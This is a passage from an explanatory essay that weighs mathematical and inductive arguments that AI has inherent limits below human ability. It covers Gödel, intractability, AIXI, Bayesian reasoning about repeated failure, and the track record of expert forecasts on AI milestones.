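The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is to step 3. The mathematician can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To show that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system complicated enough to prove everything a person would accept as proved. Even experts misjudge much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege believed that his axioms for arithmetic were consistent until Bertrand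 Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction.

Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they could establish in principle. But then the argument is about ideal mathematicians who never finally accept anything false, rather than real ones. Nobody has shown that people can reason this reliably, so Penrose assumes much of what he is trying to prove.

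People can also face statements like G. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this doesn't make their minds more powerful than his. Turing had already answered the argument in another way in a 1947 lecture, by pointing out that Gödel's theorem limits systems that never contradict themselves, and doesn't show how intelligent a machine can be if it sometimes makes mistakes, as people do.

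### Limits on prediction

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's theorem with a limit from the study of chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If someone measures such a system with an error of ε and can tolerate an error of δ, their predictions remain useful for a time of

*T* = (1/λ) × log(δ/*C*ε),

where λ is the rate at which errors grow and *C* is a constant. Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every day and that *C* is 1. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.001 degrees and can tolerate an error of one degree can predict about ten days ahead. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only another ten days, and a faster computer adds nothing.

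Ganguly argues that an agent also cannot work out its own *T* for every possible chaotic environment. The paper only sketches the proof, and even if the proof were complete, an agent could still estimate *T* for a particular environment, such as the weather. Ganguly suggests that errors in a language model's long chains of reasoning may be a similar limit, but calls the comparison illustrative and not empirical. People have no advantage here, since they have to predict the same chaotic systems from imprecise measurements.

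### Problems that take too long

A computer can solve some problems in principle but not in any reasonable time. The usual example is a travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through several cities. With four cities, A, B, C and D, there are only three routes: A–B–C–D–A, A–B–D–C–A and A–C–B–D–A. (The others are the same routes in reverse.) With *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)! ÷ 2 routes, where the exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1.

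| Cities | Routes | Time to check them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years |
| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 140 trillion years |

This is the combinatorial explosion again, and better methods only delay it. A method from 1962 takes about *n*² × 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. At a billion steps per second, it would solve the problem for 30 cities in 16 minutes but need about 130,000 years for 60.

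Computer scientists usually call a method tractable if, on an input of size *n*, it takes fewer than *X* × *n*ʸ steps for some fixed *X* and *y* (*intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism*, a 2025 philosophy blog post). NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution this quickly, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. The salesman's problem is NP-hard, which means that a tractable method for it would give us one for every problem in NP.

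Most computer scientists believe that no tractable method for NP-hard problems exists, but nobody has proved it. Under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve a standard NP-hard logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions candidate refutations of this hypothesis that AI models produced in 2026. Even if one holds up, it won't by itself show that a tractable method for NP-hard problems exists.

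NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. It means that, if the usual belief is right, no tractable method finds the exact answer for every possible map. A salesman can often manage with less. If the direct road between two cities is never longer than a detour, he can get a good route in three steps:

1. He finds the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities, which a computer can do quickly. This network is shorter than the best round trip, because removing one leg from that trip would also leave a network connecting all the cities.
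2. He travels along every road in the network once in each direction. He visits every city and covers less than twice the length of the best round trip.
3. He skips cities he has already visited by going directly to the next new one, which never makes the route longer.

Other methods usually come much closer, and many large maps are easier than the worst case. In 2006 a team led by the mathematician William Cook found a route through 85,900 points from a chip-design problem and proved that it was the shortest. Some NP-hard problems are hard even to approximate well. If the distances between cities can be any numbers, even guaranteeing a route within twice the shortest length is NP-hard. But nobody has shown that people can solve such problems exactly either, and someone planning a day of errands settles for a reasonable route.

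### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved a limit that does lie below human ability. They claim that developers cannot use training on data to find a program that thinks like a person, because the task would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They accept that such a program may exist, since human thought may be a kind of computation.

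They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many perfect records of human behaviour as she likes. Each record pairs a situation, written as a string of up to *n* zeros and ones, with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a given length, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses to each situation are human-like, chance is 1%. The program has to beat this by a margin that does not shrink too quickly as *n* grows, such as 1/*n*². With that margin and an *n* of 100, its responses need to be human-like only 1.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. They call this problem AI-by-Learning.

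The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver sees examples that each consist of a string and a label, 0 or 1. The solver knows that either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing, and has to find out which. This can be extremely hard because labels may follow a simple rule and still look random, as an encrypted message does to anyone without the key. Work by Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The rest of the proof goes like this:

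1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a tractable method for AI-by-Learning.
2. The solver gives her method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. The solver tests the resulting program on new examples, repeats the whole process several times and keeps the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program.
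5. The solver now has a tractable method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Dr. Ingenia therefore has no tractable method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that no existing AI system can have solved AI-by-Learning, because each came from a method that finished in a realistic time. They say every such system must therefore behave unlike a person in an enormous number of situations, and they call these systems "decoys" that seem human only when nobody tests them rigorously. They also argue that developers can't avoid the problem by building language, perception and reasoning separately, because combining the parts would then be intractable. They consider it astronomically unlikely that anyone will build something like a human mind within the next few decades.

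### Objections to the theorem

The problem starts in step 2. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any rule that a computer can generate quickly, and need not involve people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could succeed on records of human behaviour and still fail on these examples. The proof shows only that no tractable method can learn from every possible source of examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed rules cannot be learned from examples.

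Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs". The mathematics stays the same, and the proof then seems to show that no network can learn to classify the photographs, although networks had done so years earlier. A similar substitution would "prove" that no program can learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

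Human behaviour has much structure that the proof leaves out. Chess players make legal moves, and photographs contain edges and solid objects. A learning method can have an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for rules that suit such structure. Convolution in image networks is one example. A method with suitable biases may learn quickly from human data but fail on random-looking codes.

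A defender could reply that human behaviour includes some of those codes, since people can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do this with pen and paper. If the records include the intermediate steps, the procedure may be much easier to learn. If the records leave out a secret key, a machine can't predict the encrypted message, but neither can another person. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it is easy to learn.

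Gyges's later reply, *Counting Arguments and AI*, criticises the original paper's illustration that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Gyges objects that nearly all of these are nonsense that no sensible program would consider, and that the same reasoning would rule out a phone's autocorrect. This doesn't refute the theorem, because its proof doesn't depend on counting situations. But it is a good answer to anyone persuaded by the number itself. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, has about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, and networks still learned to name what such images show.

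Even if the theorem were repaired, the forecast would not follow from it. Intractability describes how the work grows as situations get more complicated, and doesn't by itself show at what size a problem becomes impossible. The route through 85,900 points shows how large a manageable case can be. Children also count against the forecast, because they learn to behave like the people around them within a few years. If they can do this because evolution gave them a suitable brain, then the right inductive bias makes the problem manageable, and the proof gives no reason why engineers could not find one too.

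### What would limit an ideal agent

Universal AI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, place it at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence. Marcus Hutter, one of those colleagues, proposed the best-known version, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. After seeing 0101010101, for example, it gives far more weight to a short program that repeats "01" than to a long one that lists the ten digits and continues differently. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

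No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real machines can only approximate it. To find out which programs match AIXI's observations, a computer would have to know which of them will ever produce the next output, and no general method can determine this because of the halting problem. Even AIXI would have to learn about its surroundings from experience, and it could not predict the toss of a fair coin. Genewein and colleagues also warn that an AI far above human level would not be omnipotent, and might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

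These limits leave machines a great deal of room to exceed human ability. They do not separate machines from people either, because nobody has shown that people escape the halting problem, Gödel's theorem, chaos or NP-hardness. Lucas and Penrose claimed to have found a limit that applies only to machines, and so did van Rooij and colleagues, but both arguments depend on an unproved assumption. Mathematics therefore offers no established support for premise 2.

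Universality doesn't guarantee that AI will reach human level. If a computer can calculate everything that matters in the brain's physics, which even Dreyfus granted in principle, then some program would match a person, given enough memory and time. But people might never find that program, or it might run too slowly to be useful.

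## Inferring future limits from present ones

Since no established mathematical result supports premise 2, its defenders have to argue from experience that because computers have failed at something for years, they will go on failing. Such reasoning is sometimes reasonable. Inventors failed for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, which was a good reason to doubt the idea even before physicists could explain why it was impossible. The strength of this kind of evidence depends on what people tried and the resources they had.

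### Turing's diagnosis

In 1950 Turing listed things people said a machine would never do, such as learn from experience, use words properly, have a sense of humour or enjoy strawberries and cream. They usually gave no reasons. He suspected that they were generalising, mostly without realising it, from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, and each did one narrow job and was useless for a slightly different one. People concluded that all machines must be like this.

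Turing did not object to induction in general. A burnt child who avoids fire is using it correctly. But the cases have to be varied enough. Otherwise we may decide, as he thought most English children do, that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

He traced many of the faults people saw in machines to small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, very few machines could store even a thousand digits. A machine that holds few instructions can't do many different things, so he thought complaints that machines lacked variety were really about their small storage.

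Turing's forecast shows that storage was only part of the explanation. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell them apart. He expected that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play well enough that the average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had that much memory, but no program came close. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games, and interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular sort of person, so Turing was about 25 years too early. He also underestimated the storage, since even GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 binary digits each, take up about 2,800 times as much as he allowed for. The computers of 2000 also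 lacked the methods and the training text.

### No evidence for, or evidence against

Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". People have quoted her ever since as an authority on what computers can't do. But the physicist Douglas Hartree thought she meant only that no machine built or planned at the time seemed able to "think for itself", and that she left open whether someone could build such a machine.

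Turing agreed, and added that Lovelace's lack of evidence that the engine could originate anything was not evidence that it couldn't. Babbage never finished the engine, so nobody had tried and failed to make it learn. With enough storage and speed, it could have imitated any digital machine that does learn, although this probably didn't occur to Lovelace or Babbage.

Failed attempts at a task count against a machine's ability only if they would probably have succeeded had success been possible. Similarly, not having found wine in a cellar is good evidence that there is none if someone has searched every shelf, but not if no one has gone down to look.

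### What a year of failure is worth

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a limit is equally likely to be inherent or temporary, and that a temporary limit has a 5% chance of falling each year. If the limit is inherent, every year brings another failure. If it is temporary, the chance that it survives *n* years is 0.95ⁿ. The probability that the limit is inherent, after *n* years of failure, is therefore

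0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95ⁿ) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.95ⁿ).

After 10 years, 0.95ⁿ is about 0.60 and the probability has risen from 50% to 63%. After 30 years it is 82%. Defenders of premise 2 are right that long failure is evidence for their view, but its strength depends heavily on the assumed chance of success:

| Assumed chance that a temporary limit falls | Probability of "inherent" after 10 years | After 30 years |
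|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 90% | 99.9% |
| 5% a year | 63% | 82% |
| 1% a year | 53% | 57% |
| None for 25 years, for lack of computing power, then 5% a year | 50% | 56% |

In the last row, the forecaster expects 25 years of failure whether or not the limit is inherent, so those years provide no evidence either way. Image recognition was in roughly this position in the 1980s. Computers were far too slow to train a network like AlexNet, so the failure to recognise photographs then could not show whether neural networks would ever be able to do it.

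The starting probability also matters. A forecaster who begins with a 10% probability that the limit is inherent reaches only 34% after the limit has lasted 30 years, even if a temporary limit has a 5% chance of being overcome each year. Since nobody has proved that an inherent limit lies below human ability, a starting probability of 50% is arguably too favorable to premise 2.

The example also assumes that the forecaster knows how hard a temporary limit would be to remove. Suppose they give a 50% chance to an inherent limit, 25% to a temporary limit that has a 5% chance of being overcome each year, and 25% to a harder temporary limit with a yearly chance of only 0.5%. After 30 years of failure, the probability of an inherent limit is 65% instead of 82%, because the harder temporary limit now accounts for 28%. The chance of overcoming the limit within the next ten years has dropped from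 11% at the start to about 4%. A long run of failures is therefore better evidence about the next decade than about what computers can ever do, and even the forecast for the next decade holds only if methods and machines stay much the same.

### The opposite error

A list of barriers that AI has overcome can't show that all the remaining ones will fall, because it can't include an inherent barrier, however many there are. This is a flaw in the argument, often made by enthusiasts, that sceptics were wrong about chess, Go and translation and so will be wrong again. If there are 100 barriers, half of them inherent and half temporary, and each temporary one has a 5% chance of falling each year, about 39 will have fallen after 30 years. An enthusiast could then point to 39 victories and no permanent defeat, but 50 of the 61 barriers still standing would never fall.

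The remaining barriers are also likely to be harder than the ones already overcome, because the easier ones tend to fall first. Computers can beat the best human players at chess and Go, but nobody has yet built a robot that can do the housework in any home or a model that keeps learning for years without forgetting.

Dreyfus used his image of the man in the tree to criticize this way of thinking. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a 1963 collection of AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards the moon. Each branch does bring the climber closer, but a 30-metre tree covers less than a ten-millionth of the distance, and he can go no further once he reaches the top. Dreyfus contrasted this with approaching the speed of light, where each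 gain is harder than the last but still lies on the same path.

Feigenbaum and Feldman had also written that there was no reason to suppose machines would never reach human intelligence, since nobody had proved any obstacle insurmountable. Dreyfus rewrote the passage as the words of a fifteenth-century alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone, and the argument worked just as well. This is Turing's distinction in reverse, because a lack of proof that a goal is impossible is not evidence that present work leads to it.

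Dreyfus's comparison of AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon supports less than he wanted. He pointed out himself that people did eventually make gold from lead and reach the moon, after they had given up alchemy and tree-climbing. So the climber may have the wrong method for an achievable goal. It was also hard to tell in 1965 which methods were dead ends. Rosenblatt's perceptron looked no closer to human intelligence than the General Problem Solver did, but the perceptron's approach led to today's systems.

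Progress can also stall for practical reasons, even when no law of nature prevents it from continuing. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for AI in 2030, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical parallel. The parallel for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because of practical limitations. Concorde later flew at more than twice that speed, but airlines retired it in 2003. Someone extrapolating the trend in 1960 would have been right that passenger aircraft would fly faster than 500 knots, but badly wrong about air travel as a whole.

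### Three forecasts and what happened

In a November 1957 talk, published in 1958 with Newell as co-author, Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. According to Dreyfus, a Russian researcher called the ten-year estimate for chess "conservative". In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program had proved theorems in geometry, suggested that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963.

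None of this happened on time. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 40 years after the talk. In 1996, a program written by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra since the 1930s, though people had supplied the conjecture. Most theories in psychology still do not take the form of programs. Chess took four times as long as Simon predicted, but his critics would have been wrong to conclude from the missed deadline in 1967 that no computer would ever be champion.

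Pessimists have made errors just as large. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the *New York Times* quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. He said a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning the game. That was a fair description of the programs at the time, but AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 19 years later, in about a fifth of the time Hut had estimated.

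Both sceptics and optimists have made wrong predictions about driverless cars. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work that would be very hard for computers to take over. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows, because a driver takes in so much at once. A race across the Mojave Desert in March 2004 seemed to support them. The US defence research agency held it for driverless vehicles, and the best entry covered less than eight miles.

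Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. In October 2020 Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a taxi service with no human driver to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, and by 2026 it was carrying paying passengers in several large American cities. Its cars turn left across traffic. Levy and Murnane were probably right that nobody could write down all the rules, but the engineers didn't need a complete list, because they trained networks to recognise and predict traffic.

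The optimists were wrong about how soon and how widely this would happen. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Waymo's cars still work only in areas the company has prepared for them, and can request advice from remote staff. Bengio and colleagues cite experts who expect autonomous vehicles to remain limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulators. A low number of driverless cars that year would therefore be poor evidence that computers can't drive.

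### The 2016 survey and its results

Asking many experts the same questions in advance and grading every answer is a fairer test than citing single forecasts, which are easy to cherry-pick. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 to take a survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 responded, and that different groups of them estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones.

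Levermore (2023) graded the experts' answers after six and a half years. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, while the experts' probabilities implied about nine. He also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The experts scored 0.21, and would have done worse if they had put all the dates 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times nearer.

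The experts therefore judged the overall pace well, but it is less clear whether they knew which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% probability (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. When Levermore randomly shuffled the experts' forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. This suggests they knew something about the order, but he reported only one shuffle. He found that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

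Researchers repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different people. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the two rounds. These are some of the median forecasts, with his judgement of when AI first reached each milestone:

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
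| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as shop staff | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

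The experts surveyed in 2016 predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 group predicted nine too late and none too early, and they had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as winning at poker. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the experts had expected to take four to ten years. Alexander found almost no correlation between which tasks they expected to be solved soonest and which were.

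He suspects that many experts choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. If they always say "about six years" and the event happens in 2022, the experts asked in 2016 will seem very accurate, while those asked in 2022 will seem badly wrong. The two surveys were six years apart, and the median forecast moved three years later between them. That is halfway between the six-year shift expected if experts always gave the same number of years and the lack of any shift expected if they always gave the same date.

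The 2022 group's Putnam forecast has proved more accurate than the 2016 group's. The 2022 group predicted 2027, 24 years earlier than the 2016 group had. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The 2016 forecast was about 25 years too late.

They had also expected AI to master laundry almost thirty years before the Putnam mathematics competition. The mathematics came first, as Moravec's paradox would have suggested, and in 2026 Figure's robots still failed nearly half of their household trials, which included folding towels.

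### What experts expect now

Answers about human-level AI depend so much on the wording of the question that any single date is misleading. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Others, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The questions are nearly equivalent, yet the answers differ by 77 years. Answers also depend on whether people are asked for a date or a probability. Levermore reports that people asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked for its probability within 40 years gave 30%.

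Expectations have since moved earlier. In the 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for all occupations was much later, at 2116. The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the 2024 round, ends with "sooner than we thought".

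Other groups forecast a wide range of dates for different targets. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two popular questions on general AI. The easier one requires a system to do well on a school-leaving exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one adds expert-level questions and assembling a model kit. In July 2026 the site's forecasts were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has a harder target, AI that beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record at forecasting) in 2047.

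People disagree about much narrower questions too. The institute asked when a model would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability at 81%, and another quarter at 30%.

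Some published percentages are also easy to misread. The average expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel thought that 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario. That is a forecast of how the panel's votes will divide, not a 23% chance of rapid progress. A reader's comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, led to a correction on this point.

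Forecasters who expect fast progress have also been wrong. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on a test of software repair would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the actual figure was 74.5%.

Some experts expect a permanent barrier. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked prominent AI researchers when machines would surpass people intellectually in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki, a quarter answered "never" and 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years. None expected it within ten years, and with that period nearly over, they have been right so far. But by the reasoning above, the absence of such a machine after ten years adds little to the case for "never", because nearly everyone who thought it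 possible expected it to take more than 25 years.

### Signs that a barrier will fall

The reason people gave for a barrier has been a better guide to whether it would last than how firmly they believed in it. Bar-Hillel thought machines would need an encyclopedia that nobody could compile, Dreyfus an exact definition of danger, and Levy and Murnane the rules for a left turn. In each case the obstacle was something people couldn't write down, which mattered much less once programs could learn from examples or manage with a rough approximation. Barriers have lasted longer where examples are missing, as with the feel of a wet glass.

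Another useful sign is a method that already works on a small version of the problem, provided that scaling it up takes a manageable amount of resources. Neural networks read handwritten digits more than twenty years before they could name the objects in photographs. But a small success isn't enough, since the symbolic programs of the 1960s also solved small problems and then ran into the combinatorial explosion on larger ones. Neural networks kept improving with more data and computing. Checking whether a method keeps improving in this way is also a practical way to find out whether a researcher's early progress can lead to the final goal.

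Computers have overcome limits sooner on tasks where programs can check their answers easily and an occasional mistake does little harm. A translation with one clumsy sentence is still useful, but a car that misjudges one left turn in a thousand is unsafe, which helps to explain why driverless taxis arrived 15 years after the desert race. The same pattern suggests that robots will do chores in demonstrations long before people trust them to work alone in a kitchen.

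A weakness that persists through several changes of method gives more reason for pessimism than one that researchers have tried to fix in only one way. The Go program KataGo still had trouble with rings of stones after researchers tried more search, special training and a different type of network. This weakness is more likely to last than GPT-4's bad arithmetic was, since a calculator removed most of the arithmetic errors, but the failed fixes fall far short of proving that it will.

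Anyone who decides in advance what evidence would change their mind will find it harder to dismiss or exaggerate the result later. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what would change their minds about machines taking over AI research. The most common answer was coding ability. One participant would be impressed by 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, and others were waiting for a model that could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours.

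These signs come from perhaps a dozen cases, and it is easy to find a pattern once the results are known. The 2016 survey provides a rough check. Someone using the signs then would have predicted early success in the Putnam competition, because its problems resemble an enormous amount of published mathematics, and late success at laundry, because almost nobody had recorded the movements. Both predictions would have been right, whereas the experts got both wrong. But the same person would also have predicted early success at *Angry Birds*, since a program can practise it endlessly and get its score at once. By 2023 no program had beaten the best human players, though probably few people with large computers had tried very hard.
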